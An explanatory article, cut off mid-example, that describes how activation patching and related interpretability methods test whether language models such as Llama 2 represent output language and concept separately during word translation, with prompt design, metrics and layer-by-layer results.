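# Activation patching as a test of whether language models encode output language and concept separately

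## What activation patching is and what it is asked to show here

Activation patching is a method for finding out what the internal states of a neural network contribute to its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, and writes them over the corresponding numbers while the network processes a different input. If the output changes, the copied numbers affected it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the technique's other names.

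To translate English "cloud" into French "nuage", a language model needs both the concept to express and the language to express it in. Activation patching can directly test whether the model represents these two in a way that lets one change while the other stays the same. Researchers copy internal states from one translation into another and see which word the model outputs.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

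The models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023). Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

The computation begins by looking up a vector, a list of *d* numbers, for each token. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, *d* is 4,096. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model, and each layer adds something to them:

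$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at token position *i* after layer *j*, and $f_j$ stands for everything that layer *j* computes. Each such vector is called a latent. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, so researchers call this accumulating vector the residual stream.

Each $f_j$ consists of attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each attention head weighs the current and earlier tokens and adds a mixture of their information to the current position. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. The inputs to $f_j$ stop at position *i*, so no information flows from a later token to an earlier one.

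After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Because the model computes its prediction from the final position's vector alone, the meaning of an earlier word can affect the prediction only if attention heads move it to that position. Much of what follows depends on the layer at which this happens.

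### One patch, step by step

Call the prompt that supplies the latents the source prompt, *S*, and the prompt that receives them the target prompt, *T*. A patch at layer *j* is then the assignment

$$h_i^{(j)}(T) := h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

The positions *i* and *i′* may differ, because the prompts need not be equally long.

The running example comes from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, the study that first put the language-and-concept question to this test. Each of their prompts shows five translated word pairs and then a word still to be translated. The source prompt asks for the concept BOOK to go from German into Italian, and the target prompt asks for LEMON to go from French into Chinese. (Capitals mark a concept, as distinct from the words for it in any language.) A patch at the last token runs as follows:

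1. Run the model on the source prompt. Undisturbed, it would answer "libro".
2. Store the latent at the last token after layer *j*.
3. Run the model on the target prompt. Up to layer *j* this run is an ordinary one.
4. Overwrite the latent at the last token after layer *j* with the stored one.
5. Let the remaining layers recompute. They now work with a vector from the source prompt at the last position and with the target prompt's own vectors everywhere before it, so attention heads can still fetch information from the French word for lemon.
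6. Read the probabilities of the possible answers.

Four answers matter:

| | Italian (source output language) | Chinese (target output language) |
|---|---|---|
| BOOK (source concept) | "libro" | "书" |
| LEMON (target concept) | "limone" | "柠檬" |

If the model outputs "柠檬", the patch left the answer unchanged, and if it outputs "libro", the patch transferred both the language and the concept from the source prompt. The other two outputs are the informative ones because neither prompt would produce them on its own. "Limone" means that the patch changed only the language, and "书" means that it changed only the concept. Dumas and colleagues obtained "limone" by patching the last token in middle layers and "书" by patching the word to be translated.

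How the two prompts differ determines what a patch can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in latents from "The Louvre is in" helps locate where the model processes the landmark. Patching in latents from an Italian version of the original sentence keeps the landmark fixed and helps locate where the model stores the language of the prompt. A patch also copies information the prompts share, but this doesn't change the output because the target run already contained it. In the translation example, both prompts call for a one-word translation, so patching can't show where the model stores that information. The direction of the patch also matters, because restoring a lost answer tests whether a latent is sufficient for it, while disrupting a correct answer tests whether the latent is necessary.

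### Additive and entangled coding

Dumas and colleagues set out two pictures of how a model might represent a word's meaning and its language. In the additive picture, a latent is a sum,

$$z = z_{\text{concept}} + z_{\text{language}},$$

and the two terms lie in separate subspaces, that is, in two sets of directions at right angles to each other which together span all *d* dimensions. Changing the language then means exchanging one term. The step from German to Italian would be the same vector for BOOK as for LEMON, and taking it would leave the concept term exactly where it was.

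In the entangled picture, there is no such split. The latents for "Buch" and "libro" are separate items, and any change that alters the language also alters the concept. A model with a shared concept term needs one mechanism per output language to put a concept into words, while a model with entangled latents needs one for every pair of input and output languages. Ten languages would require 10 mechanisms in the first case and 90 in the second.

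A real model may lie between these extremes. For instance, a concept term might be mostly common to all languages but vary slightly with each. A successful swap also does not establish the additive formula by itself. Patching a whole latent replaces every direction in it at once, so the output "limone" shows only that the language had reached the last token at a layer where the concept had not. It is easier to show that language and concept are separated across layers or token positions than that they occupy separate subspaces of one vector, and evidence for the former does not establish the latter.

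### What the logit lens found

Before anyone patched translation prompts, the best-known evidence on the question came from the logit lens. This technique applies the unembedding, which normally follows the last layer, to latents from earlier layers, producing a next-token prediction for every layer.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 percent English and only 0.13 percent Chinese. When a prompt asked for the Chinese translation of French "fleur", the final layer gave the correct "花", but intermediate layers gave the English "flower". The pattern held across many words and all three model sizes. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens decoded almost no information up to layer 40. Its predictions had an entropy of about 14 bits, compared with about 15 for a uniform distribution over the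 vocabulary. The English word dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word took over only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of each latent points in directions that affect the output scores. This share was low, around 20 percent on their normalized scale, until layer 70, and then rose to 30 percent, so most of the latent was invisible to the lens. They proposed that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that belongs to no language but lies closer to English words than to others, because English made up most of the training data. On this reading, "flower" is the nearest available label for the concept FLOWER, and Llama 2 need not translate into English before Chinese. The lens cannot distinguish a latent that encodes the concept from one that encodes the English word, so its results don't show whether the coding is additive or entangled.

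In newer work, the reading looks more dependent on the method used. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined the same latents with the logit lens, with a "tuned" lens that learns a correction for each layer, and with a statistical model that finds which language's cluster of latents is nearest to a given latent. On open-ended questions, the plain logit lens assigned considerably more probability to English than the other two methods did. Results also varied by model, with English a weaker competitor in Aya 23 and Apertus, whose training was more multilingual, than in Llama 2. Bayazit and colleagues could not determine which method is most accurate, because nobody can observe the "internal language" independently. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) also cautions that the logit lens can be badly calibrated, above all in early layers, because training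 never fits intermediate latents to the unembedding.

### Why finding information does not show its use

Even a perfect lens could show only that information about language or concept is present in a latent, not that later layers use it. Two other common methods have the same limit. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the language of a word, from latents. With embedding similarity, researchers compare latents directly, for example those for "cat" and "chat", and take closeness as a sign of shared meaning. In all three methods, researchers observe a run without changing it.

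In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. Trained models show milder versions of this mismatch. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), relations between a concept and its parent category were often readable from the latents of Qwen3 14B, but the directions that revealed them had only weak control over the model's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches both ways in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain latents in the final layer, but patching those latents no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, patches flipped the answer even where probes recovered little about the count.

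That last case is a warning about patching too, because a patch that changes the output shows that the latent matters but not exactly what it carries. The two kinds of evidence work best together, and they sometimes agree. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the logit lens and last-token patches, applied to the same prompts, mostly pointed to the same layers. But patching has an advantage in testing for separate encoding, because a researcher can try to change the concept without changing the language. If the model then expresses the new concept fluently in the original language, later layers can use the two independently, at least on those prompts.

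### Where the method came from

Activation patching took shape between 2020 and 2023, in studies of other questions. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed mediation analysis from statistics, where it can separate a drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through, for example, the aspirin patients take for its side effects. Their mediators were neurons and attention heads in GPT-2. They gave the model a prompt beginning "The nurse said that", set a neuron or attention head to the value it takes when the prompt begins "The man said that", and measured how far the model's preference shifted from "she" toward "he".

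Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, swapped vectors between two inputs to test whether a model followed a particular algorithm for handling negation. The 2021 paper by Geiger, Lu and colleagues explains the logic with addition. Suppose a network adds 1, 2 and 3, and the hypothesis is that a certain location inside it holds the sum of the first two numbers. Replacing the value there with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6 should then change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other result counts against the hypothesis. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a variant called causal tracing. They added random noise to the words "The Space Needle", so that the model would probably lose the answer "Seattle", and then restored one latent at a time to see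 which brought the answer back.

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) is the closest forerunner of the translation experiments. Variengien and Winsor patched the last token between prompts with different questions about different stories. When the source prompt's question was about the city and the target prompt's story was about Bob in Paris, patching in the middle layers made the model answer "Paris", which answers the source's question from the target's story. Across 18 models and 15 tasks, the probability of such a mixed answer was at least 70 percent of the normal probability of a correct answer in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. The experiment of Dumas and colleagues has the same design, with an output language in place of the question and a word to be translated in place of the story. They first reported it for Llama 2 in a 2024 workshop paper, *How Do Llamas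 Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues), and extended it to other model families in the version that appeared at the ACL conference in 2025.

Dumas and colleagues also use function vectors to explain their results. A function vector is formed from the context and determines which task the model performs. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built these vectors by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over many prompts for one task, then summing the averages. They found that adding the vector for English-to-Spanish translation to an unrelated prompt could make a model translate. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the output language may reach the last token as a function vector, as part of an instruction that the model assembles from the five example pairs before the concept arrives.

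## Choosing the prompts, the words and the measurements

To show that patching can change language and concept separately, the experimenter needs two prompts that differ in both and must be able to tell every possible answer from the others. Dumas and colleagues met these conditions by having the model translate single words. Later studies reuse their design, including *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026).

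### The two prompts

The template comes from Wendler and colleagues, who gave the model four solved translations before the word in question. Dumas and colleagues used five. For the running example, the source prompt looks like this (the words in the solved lines are only illustrations):

```
Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"
Deutsch: "Wolke" - Italiano: "nuvola"
Deutsch: "Brücke" - Italiano: "ponte"
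Deutsch: "Vogel" - Italiano: "uccello"
Deutsch: "Schlüssel" - Italiano: "chiave"
Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "
```

And this is the target prompt:

```
Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪"
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "花"
Français: "porte" - 中文: "门"
Français: "cheval" - 中文: "马"
Français: "citron" - 中文: "
```

Each prompt stops right after an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer. Because both prompts end in the same character, a last-token patch replaces a latent with one from a position that has the same function. *Language Defaults Before Content* achieves this for whole sentences by ending every prompt with the name of the output language and a colon.

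The prompts differ in concept, output language and input language. If they shared a concept, "libro" would be correct for both the old concept and the new one, so researchers couldn't tell whether patching had transferred the concept. The same is true of a shared output language. Using different input languages makes it harder to mistake a German-specific code for a general one, because a latent taken from a German word has to work in a prompt that is otherwise French. But researchers can't tell the input language from the answer, so they can only detect its influence by comparing several language pairs.

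Heimersheim and Nanda advise keeping differences between prompts small in exploratory work, because patching traces the effects of whatever differs. The translation design uses prompts that differ more, but this works because each combination of concept and output language has its own answer.

### From words to a probability

Most concepts have several correct translations. A French shop may be a "magasin", a "boutique" or a "commerce", and a measurement that accepts only one of them will understate how well the model knows the answer. Dumas and colleagues therefore took their word lists from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that groups words by sense. For a concept *C* and a language $\ell$, they write $w(C^{\ell})$ for the set of tokens that can begin a valid word, and add up the probabilities:

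$$P(C^{\ell}) = \sum_{t \,\in\, w(C^{\ell})} P(\text{next token} = t)$$

For CAT in German, the valid words are "Katze" and "Kater", and the set contains tokens such as "Katze" and "Kat". The sum uses only the probabilities from a single run, so the model doesn't have to generate text.

It is less obvious how many beginnings of a word to count. Wendler and colleagues included every token that is a prefix of the word, with or without a leading space, such as "f", "fl" and "flow" for "flower". For Chinese and Russian they added tokens that stand for single bytes, because a tokenizer can split a character into bytes. Sets this broad miss few correct answers, but they also include wrong ones, because thousands of English words begin with "f" and the common Chinese characters share just six first bytes.

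The synonym lists have a similar problem. According to the README of *llm-lang-agnostic* (Butanium, 2024), the code that Dumas and colleagues published, the lists start from one translation of each word, look up every sense of that translation in BabelNet, and collect the words for all those senses. An ambiguous word can therefore add words for an unrelated meaning. Körner and colleagues tried BabelNet for their own, more abstract vocabulary but dropped it because the lists were still too broad after filtering. The list for "acid", for example, included many street names for LSD.

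BabelNet also covers some languages much better than others. Of the concepts that *Generating Concept Lexicalizations via Dictionary-Based Cross-Lingual Sense Projection* (2026) examines, 93.9 percent have at least one Spanish word, compared with 83.7 percent for French, 75.0 percent for Chinese and 17.5 percent for Urdu. A low $P(C^{\ell})$ in a poorly covered language may therefore reflect missing synonyms as much as a failed patch. Comparisons between layers are more reliable than comparisons between languages, because the word lists stay the same across layers.

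### Reading the four probabilities

Suppose that a last-token patch from the source prompt into the target prompt produces the following next-token distribution. The numbers and the way the words split into tokens are invented.

| First token | Probability | Begins | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lim" | 0.52 | "limone" | LEMON in Italian |
| "柠" | 0.11 | "柠檬" | LEMON in Chinese |
| "lib" | 0.09 | "libro" | BOOK in Italian |
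| "lem" | 0.08 | "lemon" | LEMON in English |
| "li" | 0.05 | "libro" or "limone" | none |
| "书" | 0.01 | "书" | BOOK in Chinese |
| "图" | 0.01 | "图书" | BOOK in Chinese |
| all others | 0.13 | | none |

With *S* for source and *T* for target, the sums fill a two-by-two table:

| | Italian (source output language) | Chinese (target output language) |
|---|---|---|
| BOOK (source concept) | $P(C_S^{\ell_S})$ = 0.09 | $P(C_S^{\ell_T})$ = 0.02 |
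| LEMON (target concept) | $P(C_T^{\ell_S})$ = 0.52 | $P(C_T^{\ell_T})$ = 0.11 |

Before the patch, nearly all the probability should be in the lower right cell. After the patch, most of it is in the lower left cell, so the patch changed the language and kept the concept. The columns add up to 0.61 for Italian and 0.13 for Chinese, and the rows add up to 0.63 for LEMON and 0.11 for BOOK.

The probabilities in the four cells sum to 0.74. Part of the remaining 0.26 went to English "lemon", which is why Dumas and colleagues also track the English words for both concepts. If the four cells and the English words together hold little probability, the patch has probably damaged the run, and the ratio between the cells deserves little weight.

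Published plots show averages over many prompt pairs. An average of 0.5 for LEMON in Italian can mean that every pair gave a value near 0.5, or that half the pairs switched completely and the other half did not switch at all. These would be different findings about the layer, and telling them apart requires the values for individual pairs.

### Building the pairs

The measurement works only if no token counts toward two cells. Dumas and colleagues enforce this when they choose which source word goes with which target word:

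1. Load the BabelNet word lists for all languages in the experiment.
2. Form every combination of a source word and a target word, and shuffle the combinations.
3. Take the next combination. If both words express the same concept, skip it.
4. If any two of the token sets have a token in common, skip it.
5. Otherwise keep it, and stop once there are 200 pairs.

According to the paper, the words usually come from the 200 "picturable" words of Basic English, a simplified vocabulary. These words name things one can draw, such as "ant" and "apple". In December 2024 the README still listed the dataset built from them among extras not yet in the paper, so anyone repeating the experiment should check which word file a script loads.

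Step 4 is stricter the more prefixes of a word it counts. "Libro" and "limone" both start with "li", so counting every prefix, down to single letters, rules out the running example of BOOK and LEMON in Italian. If only the tokenizer's first token counts, the pair is allowed as long as the two words have different first tokens, as they do in the invented distribution above.

The filter removes cognates and loanwords in particular. "Banana" is the same word in English and Italian, so BANANA is excluded wherever an experiment tracks both languages. Longer synonym lists can exclude more concepts, because each added word might match one in the other language. "Volume" can mean a book in both English and Italian, so including it would exclude BOOK. Wendler and colleagues removed words that shared a first token with their English translation, such as "photographier" ("photograph"), and were left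 with 139 words for Chinese, 115 for Russian, 104 for German and 56 for French. Some of these losses came from faulty machine translations, but French, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, lost the most words.

Whether this is a serious drawback depends on how models translate cognates. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and tested it on word translation throughout training. The model first learned the word pairs that share all their tokens, then those that share some, and last those that share none. Early in training, it often copied the input word instead of translating it. A model can therefore translate some cognates correctly by copying tokens, without using a shared concept. Excluding cognates prevents such copying from being mistaken for evidence of a shared concept, but the results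 then apply only to words that a model can't translate by copying.

Most studies have also used only common, simple nouns, because they needed words with distinct first tokens. Körner, Matveev and colleagues measured accuracy on whole words instead, so they could include verbs, adjectives, adverbs and identical cognates (4.4 percent of their word pairs).

### Why 200 pairs are fewer than 200 observations

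In the main last-token experiment, the 200 pairs contain 41 different source concepts and 38 different target concepts, so each concept appears about five times on average. If all 200 picturable words had been usable, 200 random pairs would have included about 127 different source concepts. The usable pool for these languages was therefore probably close to 40 words on each side.

This affects the error bars. Dumas and colleagues report 95 percent Gaussian confidence intervals, which extend about $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$ on either side of the mean, where *s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of observations. The formula treats the observations as independent. But if the model has a weak grasp of one Italian word, all five pairs that contain it will tend to come out low together. For groups of *m* observations with correlation $\rho$ inside each group, the number of independent observations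 is effectively

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With *n* = 200, *m* = 4.9 and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 68. If *s* is 0.4, the interval widens from ±0.055 to ±0.095. In the extreme case, where all pairs with the same source concept behave identically, there are only 41 independent observations and the interval is ±0.12. Repeated target concepts can widen it further.

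This matters for small differences, such as whether one patch works slightly better than another or whether a curve turns at layer 15 or 16, but not for an effect that raises a probability from near zero to most of the total. Two simple remedies are to resample concepts instead of pairs when computing the interval, and to repeat concepts less often. In *When Meanings Meet*, for example, Körner and colleagues built 256 pairs from 398 different nouns in Multi-SimLex, a set of 2,147 concepts with human translations. Neither remedy accounts for the choice of languages or template. If the prompts are German–Italian and French–Chinese, an interval over words describes only how much the result varies between words in those prompts.

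### Other ways to measure the effect

First-token probability is easy to compute and read, but it depends exponentially on the model's scores. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A gradual change over several layers can therefore look like a sudden step, which is a reason for caution about any exact onset layer taken from a probability plot.

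**The log-probability difference** avoids this. To follow the language, one takes

$$\log P(C_T^{\ell_S}) - \log P(C_T^{\ell_T}),$$

which is log(0.52/0.11), or about 1.6, in the invented example. To follow the concept, one compares LEMON with BOOK in the same language. Anything that raises both answers equally cancels out, and a partial effect is visible before it changes the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric most when several disagree. They also describe its typical false positive, in which a patch that merely damages the run improves the score. Suppose that "柠檬" falls from 0.9 to 0.001 while "limone" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The difference moves from −13.7 to −2.3, a large shift toward Italian, although the model now gives neither answer. One has to look at the two probabilities separately to notice.

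Both metrics score only the first token, which can be misleading. Körner and colleagues note that "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token, so a model that is starting the wrong word can get full credit. *Copy First, Translate Later* reports a real example, in which the model was asked for the French translation of German "irrtümlich" (mistaken). It copied the initial "irr" and went on to "irréparable" instead of "erroné".

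**Exact match** on the whole word removes this error. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner and colleagues let the patched model generate five tokens, cut the output at the first quotation mark and compared it with the expected word. They also accepted longer answers that began with that word, such as "absence of desire" for "absence". This kind of rule has to compare complete words, because otherwise it would accept "organizer" for "organ".

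Exact match tends to undercount correct answers. Their list gave only "wife" for French "femme", so the equally good "woman" counted as wrong, and they added a manual classification of errors to address this. Exact match also gives no partial credit, so a patch that moves the correct answer from hundredth to second place scores zero, while one that moves it from second to first scores a full point. This makes exact match better suited to confirming an effect than to finding the layer where it begins.

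Automatic language identification becomes useful when the output is longer than a word. *Language Defaults Before Content* uses prompts that ask for whole sentences and labels the language of each output with the fastText classifier. The classifier can be unreliable on single short outputs in closely related languages, so the paper also counts characters that only one of the two languages uses, such as æ and ø for Norwegian and ä and ö for Swedish. This count often can't identify the language of a single word, such as "bok", which means "book" in both languages and contains none of these letters.

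Such counts can also be close to their maximum before any patch. In the same study, 91.8 percent of the unpatched translations into Kashmiri already counted as Hindi. A patch from a Hindi prompt could raise that figure only slightly, and the study left this language pair out of its comparison of onset layers.

Measures of language can't replace measures of content. *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (2026) studied models that answer questions about text in images. The intervention added the average difference between English and another language to the final latent. This raised the share of Latin script in the answers to between 0.386 and 0.660, depending on model and language, while a random vector of equal length produced at most 0.146. Recovery of the correct English answer reached only 0.053 to 0.137. A study that measured only script would have overestimated how much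 of the answer the intervention recovered.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics on each run and comparing them, since running the model takes most of the compute. For single-word translation, the four summed probabilities, the two log differences and a whole-word check on a sample of outputs compensate for each other's main weaknesses.

### What to check before patching

The model must be able to solve both prompts without a patch. The pair-construction algorithm does not test this, but Dumas and colleagues plot the mean accuracy on the unpatched source and target prompts as reference lines. When Körner and colleagues ran the same check on EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model for European languages, the model largely failed on prompts with Welsh or Swahili as the input or output language. If a patch has no effect in such a language, the reason may be that the model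 cannot produce the right word even without a patch.

A patch meant to change the concept needs one more baseline, how accurately the unpatched model translates the source concept between the target prompt's languages. In the running example, this means translating "livre" from French into Chinese. If the model does this correctly only 60 percent of the time, a patch that produces "书" in 60 percent of cases works as well as can be expected.

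The positions to patch depend on how the prompts are tokenized. Tokenizers differ, and a quotation mark may merge with the space before it, so it helps to print the tokens of a few prompts and confirm that the source and target prompts end in the same token. A concept patch uses the last token of the word to be translated, and words have different numbers of tokens. Information flows only forward, so Dumas and colleagues can cut the source prompt off after "Buch" and copy the latent at its end.

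Layer numbers often cause confusion. In the formula for the residual stream, the layers of Llama 2 7B run from 1 to 32, and 0 denotes the vectors before the first layer. Dumas and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 31 in their plots. Two tests can catch a numbering mistake. Copying a prompt's latents into a run on the same prompt must leave the output unchanged, and a last-token patch after the final layer must reproduce the source prompt's prediction exactly, since the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. For comparing models of different depths, a layer's relative position is more informative than its number. Layer 24 is 71 percent of the way through Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, but 75 percent of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32.

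Dumas and colleagues implemented their experiments in NNsight, a Python library for reading and overwriting a model's internal vectors during a run (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). Their repository includes the finished word lists, so replicating the experiments doesn't require access to BabelNet. Körner and colleagues adapted this code for *When Meanings Meet* and published their version. Their version can generate several tokens under a patch, which whole-word matching requires, and it ensures that the source prompts share no solved examples with the target prompt.

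## Patching the last token one layer at a time

Dumas and colleagues first patched the last token in Llama 2 7B, one layer at a time from layer 0 to layer 31. In the running example, they took the latent from a prompt translating German "Buch" into Italian and inserted it into a run of a prompt translating French "citron" into Chinese. Each patch replaced a single latent in a fresh target run, so 200 pairs of prompts required 6,400 patched runs.

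As the patch moves up through the layers, the favoured answer changes twice:

| Patched layer | Answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" | LEMON (target) | Chinese (target) |
| 12–16 | "limone" | LEMON (target) | Italian (source) |
| 16 or 17–31 | "libro" | BOOK (source) | Italian (source) |

Layer 16 appears twice because Dumas and colleagues start the last range at 16 in their text and at 17 in a caption. The difference matters little because the curves are averages over 200 pairs, and where a range ends depends on how high a probability one requires. Variengien and Winsor marked the limits of their ranges at 80 percent of the normal probability and called this threshold arbitrary.

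"Limone" is a striking answer because neither prompt has an example of a French word translated into Italian, and the target prompt contains no Italian.

### Why the answer changes twice

In the early layers, the last-token latent still represents little more than a quotation mark in a list of word pairs. Both prompts have such a quotation mark, so swapping the latents makes little difference. The layers above the patch then get the output language from the target prompt's five solved pairs and the concept from "citron".

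By layer 12, the source latent encodes Italian as the output language, so patching it into the target run replaces Chinese with Italian. The concept has not yet reached the last token in either run. Attention heads move it there a few layers later, and they can only get it from the target prompt, which still contains the French word for lemon. The remaining layers therefore process the concept LEMON with Italian as the output language.

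The target prompt's solved pairs also remain, and they all end in Chinese. Attention heads above layer 12 could use them to restore the Chinese instruction, but the answer "limone" shows that they mostly don't. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports the same result for other tasks. In one experiment, a model received examples of naming the last item of a list, along with a patched last-token latent from a prompt for naming the first item. It named the first item in 78 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent accuracy on the original task without a patch. When the examples called for the past tense and the latent for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form in 95 percent of cases.

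A mixed state of this kind might still produce the right word by some abnormal route. Variengien and Winsor checked this for question answering in Pythia 2.8B, a model with 32 layers. They compared the patched run with an ordinary run on a prompt that combined the source's question with the target's story. The attention patterns of the later components and their direct effects on the output differed by less than 12 percent. For translation, the corresponding comparison would be with an ordinary prompt that asks for "citron" in Italian.

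Later work supports the idea that the Italian instruction is a function vector. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) patched only the outputs of the attention heads that carry function vectors, from French–English prompts into German–Russian prompts. This switched the output to English and left the concept unchanged.

In the last range, the source latent holds both BOOK and the Italian instruction. Dumas and colleagues estimate that the concept enters the last token over layers 16 to 20. Some attention heads may therefore still bring in LEMON after a patch at layer 17, but evidently not enough to outweigh BOOK.

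Patching at layer 31 must produce "libro", because this latent alone determines the prediction. Any transformer that can solve the source prompt would give the same result, however it represents language and concept. Variengien and Winsor compare patches this late to "hard-coding the model output". Only the layer at which the last range begins is informative.

### How to read an onset layer

The onset layer, the first at which a patch changes a given property of the output, is 12 for the language and 16 or 17 for the concept. A patch can transfer a property only if the source latent already holds the information in a form that later layers use, and the target run does not afterwards overwrite it with its own version.

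If each kind of information arrived at the last token in a single step, the language after layer $t_L$ and the concept after layer $t_C$, a patch at layer *j* would give

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} C_T^{\ell_T} & j < t_L \\ C_T^{\ell_S} & t_L \le j < t_C \\ C_S^{\ell_S} & j \ge t_C \end{cases}$$

The middle line is LEMON in Italian. If the concept arrived first, that line would be $C_S^{\ell_T}$, BOOK in Chinese. So the mixed answer that appears shows whether the language or the concept reached the last token first.

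In practice the information probably arrives over several layers, and then the onset layer marks neither the beginning nor the end of the process. Suppose that layer *k* adds an amount $w_k$ of language signal, for Italian in the source run and for Chinese in the target run, and that the larger total decides the answer. After a patch at layer *j*, the Italian total is the sum of $w_k$ up to *j*, and the Chinese total is the sum from *j* + 1 onward. The answer turns Italian at the first layer where

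$$\sum_{k \le j} w_k > \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k} w_k$$

If layers 9 to 14 each added an equal share of the signal, the onset layer would be 12, three layers after the writing began and two before it ended. This is only a rough guide, because the output of real attention heads can depend on what is already in the latent.

An onset layer also doesn't show where the model computed the information. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch at one layer includes the results of all earlier layers. Those results may come from other token positions. Variengien and Winsor saw their mixed answers appear abruptly between layers 14 and 15 of Pythia 2.8B. They thought it likely that the model had mostly processed the question earlier, at the question's tokens, and that attention heads then moved the result to the last position.

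Likewise, in translation the model could have represented LEMON at "citron" long before layer 16. The sweep by Dumas and colleagues shows only that the output language reaches the last token before the concept does, which doesn't establish their claim that the model "first computes the output language". Not every later study has found the same order.

A patch that changes nothing is even harder to interpret. After a patch at layer 8, the output is still "柠檬". The source latent may not yet hold the Italian instruction, the target run may later overwrite that instruction with the Chinese one, or the latent may hold it in a form that later layers don't use.

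Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found a case of the last possibility in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They gave Gemma 3 models prompts with solved examples of various tasks. Linear probes could reliably tell which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from latents at many different tokens, but patching most of these latents into prompts without examples didn't get the model to perform the task. Patching latents from the colon just before the answer worked for 12 of the 14 tasks.

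### What the early latents contain

To learn more about layers 0 to 11, Dumas and colleagues kept the French–Chinese target prompt, patched in latents from source prompts that had less and less in common with it, and measured how much probability the model still assigned to the correct Chinese answer.

The first source prompt followed the usual template, but its lines made no sense as translations. Each line paired two unrelated words from arbitrary languages, such as the German word for "cat" and the Italian word for "dog", and the labels "A" and "B" replaced the language names. The prompt therefore did not indicate which language to answer in. Even so, patching its last-token latent into the target run at layers 0 to 11 did not reduce accuracy.

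In the main sweep, both prompts called for translation, so a patch could have passed on that general instruction unnoticed. The latent from the random prompt can't supply it, so the target run must be able to assemble the whole instruction, including the output language, in the layers after 11.

Dumas and colleagues conclude that the last-token latent holds no information specific to the translation task in these layers. The control shows only that the model doesn't depend on such information there. The latent could hold an early trace of the instruction that makes no difference, because later layers write the instruction anyway. So the control explains why early patches in the main sweep had no effect, but it can't show whether the source latent already contained a trace of "Italian".

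The early latents do carry some information, however. When the source prompt consisted only of the label "B:" and a quotation mark, the probability of the correct answer began to fall at layer 4. Before that layer, the source and target latents are nearly interchangeable because both come from the same token. Dumas and colleagues think that from layer 4 onward the target prompt's latent also encodes that the quotation mark introduces the translated word. The model cannot infer this from the bare prompt.

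Replacing every quotation mark in the random prompt with "@" produced the opposite pattern. Patches in the earliest layers lowered the probability, while patches at layers 5 to 11 had little effect. This fits the same explanation. At first the latent mainly represents the symbol itself, so "@" is a poor substitute for a quotation mark. By layer 5, the model has turned either symbol into a general marker for the position of the answer, so a latent from one prompt works in the other.

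So the patches at layers 5 to 11 of the main sweep copied something the model's output depends on. They appeared to have no effect because the source and target had the same marker.

Finally, Dumas and colleagues randomly shuffled the characters of the "@" prompts to remove the remaining structure. The probability of the correct answer became very low, though to their surprise not zero. They take this to confirm that the model can't solve the task without the position marker. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the other controls, because a latent from shuffled characters could disrupt the later layers in many ways besides lacking a marker.

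### Decoding the latent in a different prompt

The start of the last range is similarly ambiguous, because the model answers "libro" only if BOOK outweighs LEMON, which attention heads bring in from "citron". BOOK might have reached the last token earlier, for example at layer 13, but been outweighed by LEMON until layer 16.

Dumas and colleagues tested this with a technique from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, which decodes a latent by patching it into an unrelated prompt designed to make the model express what the latent contains. Here the prompt simply repeats things:

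```
king king
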